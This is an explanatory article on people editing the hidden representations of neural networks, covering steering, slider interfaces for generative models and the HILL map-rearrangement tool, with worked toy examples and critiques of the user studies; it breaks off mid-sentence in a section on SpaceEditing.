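# Human editing of learned model representations that people do not fully understand

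## What it means to edit a learned representation

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Between input and output, the network computes other numbers that stand for the input at that stage, and together these are its representation of the input. Each of those numbers, or more generally each direction in the space they span, is a dimension. Researchers often call these dimensions "latent", meaning that they came from training rather than from a person's design.

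A representation can be very small. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) used models that represent simple images of 64 by 64 pixels with five numbers each. A large language model, a network that learns to continue text, uses thousands of numbers for each word or piece of a word.

An edit is any deliberate change that a person makes to a model's hidden values or to the weights that produce them. Many papers call it an intervention. Editing is attractive because changing a few numbers may take seconds, while retraining a model takes time and data. But the person has to know or guess what those numbers do.

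### A model with two hidden numbers

An invented classifier is enough to show the arithmetic. It decides whether a photograph contains a bird, and just before the decision it holds two hidden values, *a* and *b*. It answers "bird" when the following score lies above zero:

score = 2*a* − *b*

Suppose *a* tends to be high when a picture contains feathers. A photograph of a feathered hat has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 0.5, so its score is 1.5 and the classifier wrongly answers "bird". A person who notices the mistake sets *a* to 0, which lowers the score to −0.5 and changes the answer to "no bird". A photograph of a feather duster has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = −0.5, so its score is 2.5. The same edit lowers that score to 0.5, but the classifier still answers "bird" because the score is above zero.

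In both photographs, the edit lowered the score by exactly 2. It changed the answer only where the score was less than 2 above the cutoff. That margin depends on *b*, which the editor did not change. Steering a large model, which means adding a multiple of a chosen direction to its representation while it runs, can have similarly uneven effects. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength steered too weakly on some inputs and too strongly on others.

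### Why a dimension need not match a human idea

The bird classifier is a convenient example because *a* goes with feathers, but training doesn't guarantee such a match. The classifier could instead use *c* = *a* − *b* and *d* = *a* + *b*, with the last step computing 1.5*c* + 0.5*d*. Every photograph would get the same score as before, because 1.5(*a* − *b*) + 0.5(*a* + *b*) = 2*a* − *b*, so both versions would fit any collection of photographs with correct answers equally well. But *c* and *d* each mix feathers with whatever *b* responds to, so editing either one has a different effect from editing *a* or *b*. For the feathered hat, *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 1.5, and setting either one to 0 leaves a score of 0.75 and the answer "bird".

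Apart from scale, this is the 45-degree rotation that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses to make the same point about features, the directions or units in a model that respond to some recognisable property of the input. After the rotation, every neuron, or single computing unit, responds to the same two features, but no information is lost, and rotating back restores one feature per neuron.

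Training on unlabelled data provably cannot guarantee the "disentangled" representations that researchers had hoped for, in which separate dimensions represent separate factors such as an object's pose and the lighting. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) summarises the proof. Given a process that generates data from independent hidden factors, one can construct another process whose factors are mixtures of the original ones and which produces the same data with the same probabilities. A representation that separates the factors of one process must mix the factors of the other, and no amount of data is enough to determine which process is the real one.

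The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that suitable built-in assumptions can exploit, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020) explains. But when Locatello's group trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variance among the models. The settings and the random starting point seemed to matter more, and the researchers found no way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels.

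Editing one feature can also change another, because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. In the smallest case that Shi and colleagues work through, a single number is 1 when only one property is present, −1 when only another is, and 0 when neither is. If both are present, they cancel to 0 and the later steps proceed as if both were absent. This seldom happens when the properties are rare, so the network can represent two features in one dimension. An editor who sets that number to 0 to suppress one property also suppresses the other.

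*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how much two networks can differ internally while producing the same output. One was a small network from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked and letting the program vary them. It takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, and the complete picture is a skull. The researchers trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce that skull, which it did almost exactly. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. A rotation of the kind described above might have explained this difference, so the researchers also tried other sets of axes and random directions, but the disorder remained.

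This is a position paper about a toy setting, and its claim that large models may be in the same state is a hypothesis. The comparison has held for at least one other picture, a butterfly discussed in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), where ordinary training again produced a nearly identical image with far less regular internals. Good outputs are therefore no evidence that a model's internals will be easy to edit.

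### Where edits act and how long they last

The lightest edits change values in a representation while the model runs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods for language models, lists the main operations: setting a value to zero or to its average, replacing it with the value from another input, multiplying it, or adding a chosen direction to the representation. In one experiment from the survey, researchers zeroed the neurons that respond specifically to Chinese, and the model switched its output to English. In another, researchers replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with a male-associated one. The pronouns in the text changed, as expected, but the model's answer on whether the patient was at risk of depression also changed, from yes to no. For an editor who wanted to change only the pronouns, that second change would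 be a side effect.

A person can also change the layout of the space while the model is still learning. *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets the user drag points on a two-dimensional map of the representation. The tool turns the new arrangement into an extra term in the training objective, so further training pulls the model towards that arrangement.

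Removing a feature or a neuron is a blunter edit. It prevents any later step from using that part, but it also removes everything else the part was doing. Finally, an editor can rewrite weights. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that change only a small subset of the weights and balance producing the new behaviour against preserving the old. They rate the side effects of these methods as low and those of run-time edits as moderate. The rating is a summary judgement, though, and it depends on the editor having found the right weights.

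Edits differ in how long they last as well as in where they are made. A one-case edit affects the answer to a single input, while a lasting edit changes how the model treats all later inputs. Setting *a* to 0 for the feathered hat is a one-case edit. Changing the weight 2 to 0 has the same effect on the hat, but every later photograph also gets the score −*b*. A photograph of a helicopter with *a* = −1.0 and *b* = −0.5 correctly scored −1.5 before the change. It now scores 0.5, so the classifier answers "bird", an error that checking only the hat would not reveal.

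The same change can be made as a temporary intervention or a lasting edit. An operator who leaves a steering direction on for every user has made a lasting edit without changing any weights, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes a method for translating steering signals into edits of individual model components. For the operator, the two forms differ largely in how they can be checked. The operator can read and judge a single answer, but a lasting edit also affects inputs nobody has seen yet, which is a large part of why edits need tests.

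### Naming, predicting, explaining

"Understanding" a dimension can mean at least three things, and they come apart in practice.

The weakest form of understanding is having a label for a dimension, a word or phrase for what it stands for. Some models come with labels. A concept bottleneck model, for example, scores named concepts and predicts its answer from the scores. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation as a sum of many features, few of which are active at once. People have to label these features afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one.

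A stronger grade of understanding is being able to predict what changing the dimension will do. A label does not guarantee this. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a language model with a feature labelled as mentions of tennis. The unedited model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With the tennis feature turned up to a strength of 1, it produced soccer and then basketball, but didn't mention tennis. At a strength of 2, it produced text about tennis and famous players. The label was plausible, but nobody would have used it to predict soccer and basketball at the lower strength.

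Labels can also predict the effects of edits much more accurately. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that holding a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum value produced behaviour on that theme. Holding a transit infrastructure feature at five times its maximum led the model to mention a bridge where it otherwise would not. The labels came only from texts in which the features were active, yet they correctly predicted the effects of edits where the features were inactive. Researchers need to test each feature to find out whether its label predicts the effect of an edit.

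The highest grade is being able to explain how the model uses the dimension. Someone who had edited many photographs in the bird classifier might notice that setting *a* to 0 corrects only some of the mistakes, and might learn to guess which, while someone who knows the formula can explain why. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates the general point with astronomy. Kepler derived his predictions of planetary motion from a model of ellipses and three laws, and Gauss's picture of a field spreading out from a point gave a reason for the inverse-square dependence. On this view, being able to predict something counts as understanding it only when the predictions come from a model that tracks the thing itself.

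Editing a learned representation is one of the best ways to understand it. According to interventionism, a position in the philosophy of science that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies to neural networks, we best understand causes in terms of what would change if we manipulated parts of a system. An edit is such a manipulation. But a single successful edit shows only that a change has an effect, not how it produces that effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore sets out different evidence for three increasingly strong interpretations of an intervention.

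Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six claims about a feature. The weakest is that the representation carries some information about the feature. The strongest is an account that correctly predicts the effects of changes not used to develop it. Three grades are enough for sorting human editors, though the highest may miss some of what a skilled editor understands. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) distinguishes understanding from explaining, which it treats as an attempt to pass one's mental model to someone else, so an editor may understand more than they can put into words.

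### Understanding an edit and gaining from it

An edit can raise or lower a model's performance, or how well it does its task, regardless of how much the editor understood. Ross and colleagues measure understanding by how well people can manipulate a model, and they say that performance on practical tasks has no explicit correspondence to understanding.

An edit can help even when people don't understand the representation well. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) trained a probe, a small network that predicts one property from a trained model's hidden values. They then shifted those values step by step until the probe's prediction matched a fact supplied from outside the model. In a simple image classifier, the fact was whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 53 or 54%, a small gain given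 that the edit supplied a true hint about the answer.

A traffic simulation showed a clearer gain. When one car could not detect others nearby, 86% of trials had no collisions; after edits added the missing information to that car's representation, the median rose above 99%. In another simulation, a "child" agent with a false reading of its own position had to guide a "parent" to it. The parent never succeeded without edits but succeeded in up to about 80% of runs with them, even though the researchers did not understand the code the agents used to communicate. The paper refers to human guidance but describes no human participants. The edits used facts from the data and the simulator that were always correct, whereas a person's guesses would sometimes be wrong.

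The same paper gives one reason an edit can fail even when the editor has read the representation correctly. If a model stores a property twice and the editor overwrites one copy, later steps may keep using the other. Such duplication was common in the simulations. In the parent agent, each half of the hidden values carried about 0.7 nats of information about nearby obstacles, while both halves together carried only 0.8.

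Full understanding does not make an edit beneficial either. We know everything about the bird classifier, yet setting *a* to 0 helps with a hat and hurts with a sparrow that has the same two values. On a larger scale, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), which first proved the result about disentangled representations, added that its researchers knew of no earlier work that compellingly showed such representations to be useful, even if their dimensions were readable. By 2020 Locatello and colleagues could point to uses in fairness, visual reasoning and robotics, so the earlier doubt was partly due to missing evidence.

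An editor can also feel sure of a change and be wrong. Geissler and colleagues warn that mistaking intuition for knowledge can lead to poor decisions and worse models. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) notes that human evaluation of steering remains limited. Each of the seven cases that follow therefore requires separate judgments of which of the three grades of understanding the editor had reached and how the edit affected the model's performance.

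## Moving sliders that control a generative model's hidden dimensions

A generative model produces new data, such as pictures, and many of these models compute each picture from a short list of hidden numbers. If every number has its own slider, a person can edit the representation by dragging the sliders and watching the picture change. Most of these edits are one-case edits, because they affect only the picture on the screen. Performance here means how close the person gets to the picture they want.

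### The reconstruction task

Ross and colleagues call their slider test of understanding interactive reconstruction. The model is a generator *g*, which turns a list of hidden values *z* into an output *g*(*z*). Each question has four steps:

1. The program draws two lists of hidden values, *z* and *z*′, and displays *g*(*z*) as the starting picture and *g*(*z*′) as the target.
2. The participant gets one slider for each number in *z*. Moving a slider redraws the starting picture at once.
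3. The screen shows how closely the two pictures agree. The participant succeeds when the distance between them falls to a threshold ε or below.
4. A participant who has tried for a set time without success may skip the question.

In the first experiments the threshold was 90% agreement, and participants could skip after 30 seconds of activity. An exact match was always possible because the same generator had made both pictures. The researchers expected that people could finish the task without understanding the sliders, but that those who understood them would succeed more often and with less effort.

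### Disentangled and entangled sliders

A disentangled dimension controls only one factor of the picture, such as the size of an object. If a dimension is entangled, moving its slider changes several factors together, and might alter both hairstyle and skin tone in a portrait.

To compare the two kinds, Ross and colleagues needed data whose true factors they knew. One data set, dSprites, consists of black-and-white images of a simple shape that varies in kind, rotation, size, horizontal position and vertical position. They made the other, Sinelines, by adding a straight line to a wave. The height of each curve at time *t* is

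*x* = *z*₁*t* + *z*₂ + *z*₃ sin(*z*₄*t* + *z*₅)

so the five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

Participants worked with three models of each data set, all with five hidden numbers. The first was an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together so that one compresses each example into five numbers and the other tries to rebuild the example from them. This training does not reward dimensions that people can understand. The second was a variational autoencoder, which represents each example by a range of likely values instead of a single point. Its training penalises ranges that stray far from a standard bell curve, and researchers widely believed that this penalty made the dimensions easier to understand. The third, the ground-truth model, had the true factors as its hidden numbers.

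The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but only 30 did the reconstruction task, 15 on each data set. Each worked with all three models in random order, with five targets per model. The disentanglement score in the table measures how well single dimensions match single true factors, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Data | Model | Disentanglement score | Share of targets reached | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
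|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | .75 | 4.2 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | .40 | .51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Autoencoder | .14 | .15 | 6.9 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | .83 | 4.0 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | .40 | .63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | .21 | .34 | 5.9 |

The gap between the ground-truth model and the autoencoder is large on both data sets, and it remains significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. The variational autoencoder's middle position is less certain, because its differences from the other two are not significant after that correction.

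The autoencoder's results on dSprites are another case of a model producing good output from internals that are hard to edit. It reconstructed unseen images with the smallest error of the three models, but people found it the hardest to control.

### Setting a slider once or climbing towards the target

The researchers also asked a few students to think aloud while they worked. One student who used the ground-truth model of dSprites named all five sliders during the first question. People who understood the sliders could go through the list once, because they knew which way to move each one and roughly how far.

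People who did not understand the sliders usually moved one until the agreement percentage stopped rising, went on to the next, and then started again with the first. One student found this less demanding than trying to work out what the sliders meant, and thought they could hold a conversation while doing it.

A simple example shows why climbing can work. Suppose a shape has to move ten steps to the right. Each step on one slider moves it one step right and one step up, and each step on the other moves it one step right and one step down. After *s* steps on the first slider, the squared distance to the target is (10 − *s*)² + *s*². This is smallest at *s* = 5, so a person who watches only the distance stops there, with the shape five steps too high and five steps too far left. Five steps on the second slider then bring it exactly to the target, so the person succeeds without noticing that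 either slider moves the shape diagonally.

One round of adjustments is enough here because the two diagonals are at right angles. With other sliders, adjusting the second can spoil the setting of the first, so the user has to keep going back to readjust them. A student who used a variational autoencoder trained on dSprites found sliders that moved the shape diagonally but unevenly, and had to experiment.

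Climbing also needs a distance that falls as the person gets closer. For dSprites, the researchers divided the total difference between the two images by their total brightness. If two shapes don't overlap, that distance is at its maximum however far apart they are, so a climber can't use it to tell whether a move brought the shapes closer. This may explain some of the failures with the autoencoder, though the study did not test it.

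People can edit successfully without understanding what they edit, but less reliably. Even with the autoencoders, online participants reached 15% of the dSprites targets and 34% of the Sinelines targets. We don't know how many of those successes came from climbing, because the descriptions of strategy come from about a dozen students and the success rates come from other people.

### Why guessing from examples told the models apart so poorly

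The other 60 online participants did a task closer to earlier tests of interpretability. They saw one picture or curve and had to say whether a particular hidden number was low, medium or high. The screen also showed other examples in which that number varied. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

This task did not reliably distinguish between the models. In one version, which grouped the examples on screen into low, medium and high, participants answered 75% of the dSprites questions correctly for the ground-truth model and 61% for the autoencoder. On Sinelines, they answered 65% correctly for the ground-truth model and 81% for the autoencoder. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

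Comments from students who thought aloud showed that they could match the picture to the most similar group without considering what the number did. The autoencoder made this especially easy on Sinelines, where the examples within a group sometimes varied so little that the match was obvious. The true factors, however, could be hard to see. A wave with a phase near 0 looks almost the same as one with a phase near 2π, though the first counts as low and the second as high. If a wave's amplitude is close to zero, changing its frequency hardly alters the curve.

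People's confidence did not reveal the problem either, since on Sinelines they rated it at about 3.9 out of 5 for both models. Being able to sort examples is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict what an edit will do.

### Handwritten digits and the people left out

Ross and colleagues then turned to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Nobody knows a complete list of true factors for handwriting, so the researchers could not compute the disentanglement scores they had used before. This is still a difficulty, and *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) proposes an index of how well dimensions separate that needs no true factors. Such an index describes the model's structure but does not test whether people can use it, as the reconstruction task does.

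Each online participant now worked with only one model and had seven targets, with a looser threshold of 75% agreement. With five hidden numbers, people reached 38% of targets for the autoencoder and 40% for the variational autoencoder. A version with an added penalty for statistical dependence between dimensions reached 62%. The best result, 73%, came from a semi-supervised model, which had the same penalty and a separate control for choosing the digit. The researchers trained that control on the digits' labels, so part of the model's advantage came from human knowledge.

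These figures cover 105 of the 156 people recruited, because the researchers dropped anyone who had not reached at least one of the seven targets. They wanted to remove people who had given up, and they had noticed that some participants never realised they could press the buttons that chose a digit. But the rule removed far more people from the harder models. The researchers kept 88% of participants for the semi-supervised model with ten hidden numbers but 42% for the autoencoder with ten, so they needed about 36 people to obtain 15 for the autoencoder.

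Among the participants who remained, the success rates with ten hidden numbers were 71% and 35%. If everyone the researchers excluded had reached no targets, counting them would lower these rates to about 62% and 15%. The exclusion therefore probably made the gap between the two models look smaller than it was. It also means the 35% comes from an unusually persistent or able group. Even in that group, the median participant reached only one target, the minimum for inclusion.

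None of the ten students who thought aloud about the digits said anything to suggest that they found the autoencoder comprehensible. With five hidden numbers, students rated their understanding of the dimensions at 1.4 out of 5 for the autoencoder and 3.6 for the semi-supervised model. With ten hidden numbers, the rating for the semi-supervised model fell to 2.4, although the online success rate with that model hardly changed. These results suggest that understanding can decline without much loss of success, though the ratings and success rates come from different people and only five students gave each rating.

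One student could tell what certain dimensions were doing but had trouble putting it into words, so someone may be able to predict what an edit will do without having a label for it.

Ross and colleagues accept that people may have done better with the readable models partly because these offered fewer pictures to search through, which could make a difference even if people always climbed. The autoencoder rebuilt digits most accurately, which implies that it could produce a wider range of them. But two results count against range as the main explanation. The ground-truth model of Sinelines can produce every curve exactly, and people did best with it. The semi-supervised model of the digits rebuilt them more accurately than the similar model without the digit control, and people did better with it.

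### More sliders, and previews of an edit

A realistic image generator is harder to control than five sliders for small, simple images. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) studied how 138 online participants controlled StyleGAN2, a model that generates photographic faces. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and assigned the strongest directions to the sliders in order. A slider might therefore change several features of a face, and the sliders had no labels.

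Each participant recreated 14 target faces, using 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 or 10 sliders in two designs. One design had plain sliders, and the other added a filmstrip of five small previews along each slider, showing the face at those settings. Because the effect of one slider depends on the others, every movement refreshed all the previews. Participants had to judge the match by eye. The screen no longer showed an agreement percentage, because some participants in the earlier study had relied on it and ignored what the sliders did.

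Each additional slider increased the number of movements by an estimated 19% and the number of switches between sliders by 27%. It also added about 22 seconds to the task and made the result less accurate. The true effects may be larger, because everyone worked up from one slider to ten and so had the most practice on the hardest tasks.

With plain sliders, people tended to start at the top and work down the list, and their first movements often took them further from the target because they were trying out what each slider did. With previews, they no longer moved away from the target at first, and they chose sliders in a more varied order. Dang and colleagues estimate that previews reduced slider movements by 17%, an advantage that grew with the number of sliders, and that people moved a slider past its correct position 28% less often.

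But overall, previews did not significantly improve speed or final accuracy. People may have spent the time they saved looking at the extra pictures. The previews also took between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds to update, which could have hidden a real gain in speed. On one of the two accuracy measures, though, results worsened slightly less with each added slider when people had previews.

A preview lets people predict a slider's effect without knowing how the slider works. Dang and colleagues conclude that their participants gained "interaction knowledge", meaning they learned to use the system without necessarily being able to explain it. Still, of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels. The researchers recommend showing at most three to five sliders in products for the public, but they consider this limit cautious because people might manage more if the sliders' meanings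 were clearer.

### Better directions for the sliders

Later work has tried to improve the directions. *GANSlider* computes its directions from the whole hidden space, but a direction that suits one region may fit another badly. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the space into neighbourhoods and computes separate directions for each. On photographs of wild animals, six of these local directions described the data more accurately than eight global ones. The user picks a neighbourhood on a map, then chooses from grids of images that vary along that neighbourhood's directions. Unlike the map in HILL, this map does not change the model.

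Fifteen students recreated six animal pictures with this interface and six with filmstrip sliders. The results were about equally accurate, but the new interface took more actions and more time. Li and colleagues point out that some pictures made with the new interface looked closer to the target than the measured distance suggested, though they base this on selected cases. The students found the map useful for choosing a starting point and the sliders better for fine adjustments. They found it slightly unclear in both interfaces which features each control changed, so using directions that described the data better had not made the controls much easier to understand.

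StyleGAN2 has a compact hidden space that suits sliders. Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps, have largely replaced models like StyleGAN2 for generating images from text, but their hidden spaces are harder to control with sliders. In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) generate about 5,000 images from one text prompt, find the main directions in which their content varies, and train a small set of extra weights to produce each kind of change. Sliders that look identical on screen can therefore make different kinds of edit. According to *A Design Space for Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026), a survey of 51 systems, the sliders in *GANSlider* shift a picture's hidden values, while those in *SliderSpace* change the model's weights.

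Gandikota and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, label the sliders by comparing pairs of images. In their user study, people compared grids of finished images and found the *SliderSpace* grid more diverse than the original model's in 72% of comparisons and more useful in 66%. This is evidence that the sliders add variety, but the study did not test whether people can predict or control what a slider does. Li and colleagues suspect that users may struggle to predict it.

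A more direct way to make a slider predictable is to train it on the change it should produce. *Measured Sliders* (2026) does this for properties that a program can measure in the image, such as brightness, colour temperature and the direction of the light. It then adjusts the scale so that positions on the slider correspond to comparable amounts of measured change. In tests on 553 prompts, 98.9% of sweeps along a slider moved the property steadily in one direction. Users can rely on the slider's label without knowing anything about the weights behind it, but the method cannot help with properties that nobody knows how to measure. Similar sliders now exist for text style, as in *DimSteer* (2026).

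Users can also find and repair directions themselves. *Exploring User-Centric Generative Models* (Evirgen, 2023) describes two tools for this. With GANzilla, a user sorts through groups of possible edits and keeps the promising ones. With GANravel, the user builds a direction from example pictures and then removes unwanted changes. In one case, a direction meant to add glasses also made the person look older and altered the mouth. Giving more weight to examples of young people with glasses removed the change in age, and a mask over the mouth kept it from changing. Both tools let the user try a direction on several other pictures before saving it.

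## Rearranging a map of the hidden space during training

Dragging a point in HILL, the map tool mentioned earlier, makes a lasting edit, unlike most slider edits. The user pauses training, rearranges the two-dimensional map of the hidden space, and then resumes training. Geissler and colleagues tested HILL on classifiers, so performance here means the share of examples the model classifies correctly.

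### From a dragged point to new weights

Each dot on the map stands for one example, such as a photograph, and its colour shows the correct class. A coloured cross marks the centre of each class, and a black border marks an example that the model currently gets wrong. The user can drag single dots, or drag a cross to move its whole class.

A few extra network layers compute each dot's position from the model's hidden values. HILL freezes these layers after the first epoch (one complete pass through the training data), so later movement on the map comes from changes in the model, not changes in how the map is drawn. By contrast, popular mapping methods such as t-SNE and UMAP can arrange the same data differently each time.

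Dragging a dot does not directly change the hidden values behind it. HILL turns the new layout into a penalty and adds it to the loss, the number that training reduces. In outline, the loss is

*L* = (1 − α)*C* + α*H* + λ|1 − *s*|

Here *C* is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. *H*, the human part, reflects where the user has put the centre of each class, how widely each class spreads around its centre, and how far apart the classes are. The last term keeps *s*, the scale of the model's features, close to 1, so that stretching or shrinking the whole map does not distort the penalty. The researchers set α to 0.5 and λ to 0.1.

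With α at 0.5, the user's layout has the same weight as the correct answers. Suppose a small change to the model's weights lowers *H* by 0.3 but raises *C* by 0.1, and the scale stays the same. The loss falls by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, so training favours the change. A mistaken layout can therefore make the model fit the correct answers less well.

### What a two-dimensional map hides

HILL uses a penalty because nobody can reliably convert a position on the map back into hidden values. Many different sets of hidden values have the same position, so a new position doesn't determine what the new hidden values should be.

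A model might have three hidden numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, while the map shows only *x* and *y*. Two examples with the values (1, 1, 5) and (1, 1, −5) would appear on the same spot, although they are 10 apart and a classifier could distinguish them by *z* alone. If they belong to different classes, the user sees an overlap and may drag them apart. Training then changes *x* and *y* to separate examples that were already separate in *z*. The user's layout also places no constraint on *z*, so examples that form a tight cluster on the map could still be far apart in the full space.

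HILL's map combines the model's hidden numbers instead of selecting two of them, but it still has only two coordinates. Because the map's layers stop changing after the first epoch, it may not show differences that the model learns to use later.

Geißler, Zhou and Lukowicz (2024) had already acknowledged this loss of information in *Strategies and Challenges of Efficient White-Box Training for Human Activity Recognition*, where they sketched the idea behind HILL. They suggested using other plots alongside the map, including the parallel coordinates plot, which gives every hidden number its own axis and draws each example as a line across all the axes. This plot leaves nothing out, but a layer with hundreds of hidden numbers would need hundreds of axes.

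### Fourteen people and two classifiers

Fourteen people used HILL to improve two classifiers. One sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as birds, aeroplanes and cars. The other sorted recordings from body-worn sensors, taken from the PAMAP2 dataset, into 13 human activities. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 53 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

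Both models had already trained for 25 epochs. Participants could rearrange the map at epochs 25, 30, 35 and 40, and after each round of training they saw the new map and the model's updated performance. The researchers explained the tool but set no target and recommended no strategy.

The best run on CIFAR-10 reached 87.3%, 1.6 percentage points better than ordinary training. The best run on PAMAP2 reached 75%, a gain of about 2.2 points. The first rearrangement usually made the largest difference. Geissler and colleagues report that even the worst runs beat ordinary training on both data sets, and they regard the results as strong evidence that human intuition can improve training.

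Most participants pulled stray points towards the centre of their class. Many also moved whole classes further apart, and some left a class alone if it already formed a dense, separate cluster. Others brought related classes together. One person put the animals on one side of the map and the vehicles on the other.

Some of these strategies contradict each other. A participant who had been separating similar classes wondered, "what happens if I do the exact opposite?", and tried it. Switching strategies could hurt performance. The worst run on PAMAP2 came from someone who switched between rounds, and its accuracy fluctuated most in the last two rounds.

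### Ratings of understanding followed success

After each task, participants rated several statements from 0 to 100, including "I fully understand the visualization of my model." Ratings of this statement were split between participants whose strategy had improved the model and those whose strategy had not. Ratings of how much they trusted the model and how well they felt they knew its weaknesses were split the same way.

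One explanation is that people who understood the map made better edits. Another is that people who saw their score rise concluded that they had understood the map. The study can't separate these explanations because participants gave their ratings after seeing how their edits turned out.

There is some reason to suspect the second. The researchers report that every run beat ordinary training, so even the participants who felt unsuccessful finished ahead of the baseline. But they were watching their own model's score from round to round, and it did not always rise as they hoped. One participant said the model was no longer so much of a black box, but also said, "The system is easy to use, but I'm obviously doing something wrong."

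The score could also mislead people in the other direction, because a participant might credit their drag for an improvement that more training would have produced anyway. The ratings measure only how well people felt they understood the picture. A better test of understanding would have asked them to predict, before training resumed, which classes their edit would help and by how much.

### Did human intuition cause the gain?

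The baseline in the HILL study was ordinary training without the human part of the loss. The participants' models were trained with an extra loss that shaped the hidden space, and a person chose that shape. The extra loss alone could have produced the gain.

This is plausible because the most popular strategies needed little human insight. Pulling each class together and pushing the classes apart requires only the correct labels, which the computer already has. The interface also encouraged these moves by marking the class centres and the errors. In their earlier sketch, Geißler, Zhou and Lukowicz illustrated the map with arrows showing outliers returning to their clusters and whole clusters moving apart.

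A program can do the same thing without a map or a user. One of the simplest automatic methods, contrastive loss, assigns a penalty to each pair of examples. If two examples of the same class are a distance *d* apart, the penalty is *d*². If they belong to different classes, the penalty is (*m* − *d*)² when *d* is smaller than a chosen margin *m*, and zero otherwise. With a margin of 1, a pair at a distance of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.36 if the classes match and 0.16 if they differ. Training lowers the total penalty by pulling examples of the same class together and pushing apart examples of different classes that are closer than *m*.

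Three of HILL's researchers had worked on this kind of loss a few months earlier. In *Enhancing Interpretability Through Loss-Defined Classification Objective in Structured Latent Spaces*, Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined cross-entropy with an automatic distance loss in a weighted sum, much as HILL combines cross-entropy with the user's layout. They compared four existing distance losses, then designed their own, called Latent Boost. They used three image collections, including CIFAR-10, and trained each set-up five times from different random starting points. They report that Latent Boost improved classification, produced tighter and better separated classes, and sped up training.

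The HILL study credits human intuition with much the same benefits, but Latent Boost shows that this kind of improvement doesn't require a person. The two studies used different CIFAR-10 networks, so we can't subtract one gain from the other to find what the people contributed.

HILL's own results also suggest that users' intuition was not the main cause of the improvement. People with different and sometimes opposite strategies all beat the baseline, whereas we would expect bad strategies to fall below it if intuition were the main cause. All of their runs used the extra loss. The users' choices may still have mattered, since the best runs did better than the worst. But Geissler and colleagues do not break accuracy down by strategy, and some of the difference between runs could be chance.

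Picking the best of 14 runs also exaggerates the gain. If the users' choices made no difference and the runs varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of 14 would still beat the average by about 0.85 points. Chance is a poor explanation for the worst runs, though, because they should have fallen below the average by as much.

The researchers ran no control edit, a comparison edit of the same kind and size made without human insight. They could have applied random drags of the same length, had a program tighten and separate the classes, or switched on the extra loss without changing the map. If the participants' layouts had outperformed all three, the case that human intuition helped would be much stronger, especially for edits such as grouping animals and vehicles, which draw on knowledge that the class labels do not contain.

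Participants also saw the model's accuracy on the validation data as they worked, and the researchers used the same data for the final comparison. The model never trained on those examples, but participants could keep strategies that raised the score and drop those that lowered it. This probably had a small effect because there were only four rounds, but the final figures are still not results on held-out data, meaning examples used neither to train the model nor to choose the edit.

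Geissler and colleagues address the risk of bias and overfitting. They acknowledge that participants sometimes imposed their own ideas of how the data should look, and they warn that too much user influence could make a model conform to one person's beliefs. But they argue that HILL changes neither the data nor the labels. The user's layout affects training only through the loss, where the cross-entropy term still counters it, and validation accuracy did not fall.

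That defence works against a layout bad enough to spoil accuracy on similar data. It is weaker against a bias that would appear only on different data, such as photographs from another source. The questionnaire also does not show whether participants biased the system. They gave the statement "The system biased me" a low average rating of 23 out of 100, but that rating measures the system's perceived influence on them.

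### SpaceEditing and targets in the full space

*SpaceEditing*, an earlier tool by Wei, Xia and colleagues (2022), uses a different loss that avoids one weakness of the map. It maps a layer of 512 hidden numbers to two dimensions with Isomap, which aims to preserve the distances between examples. When a user moves a point, the program finds real examples near its old and new positions and uses their full hidden values as targets.

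The calculation for each moved point has three steps:

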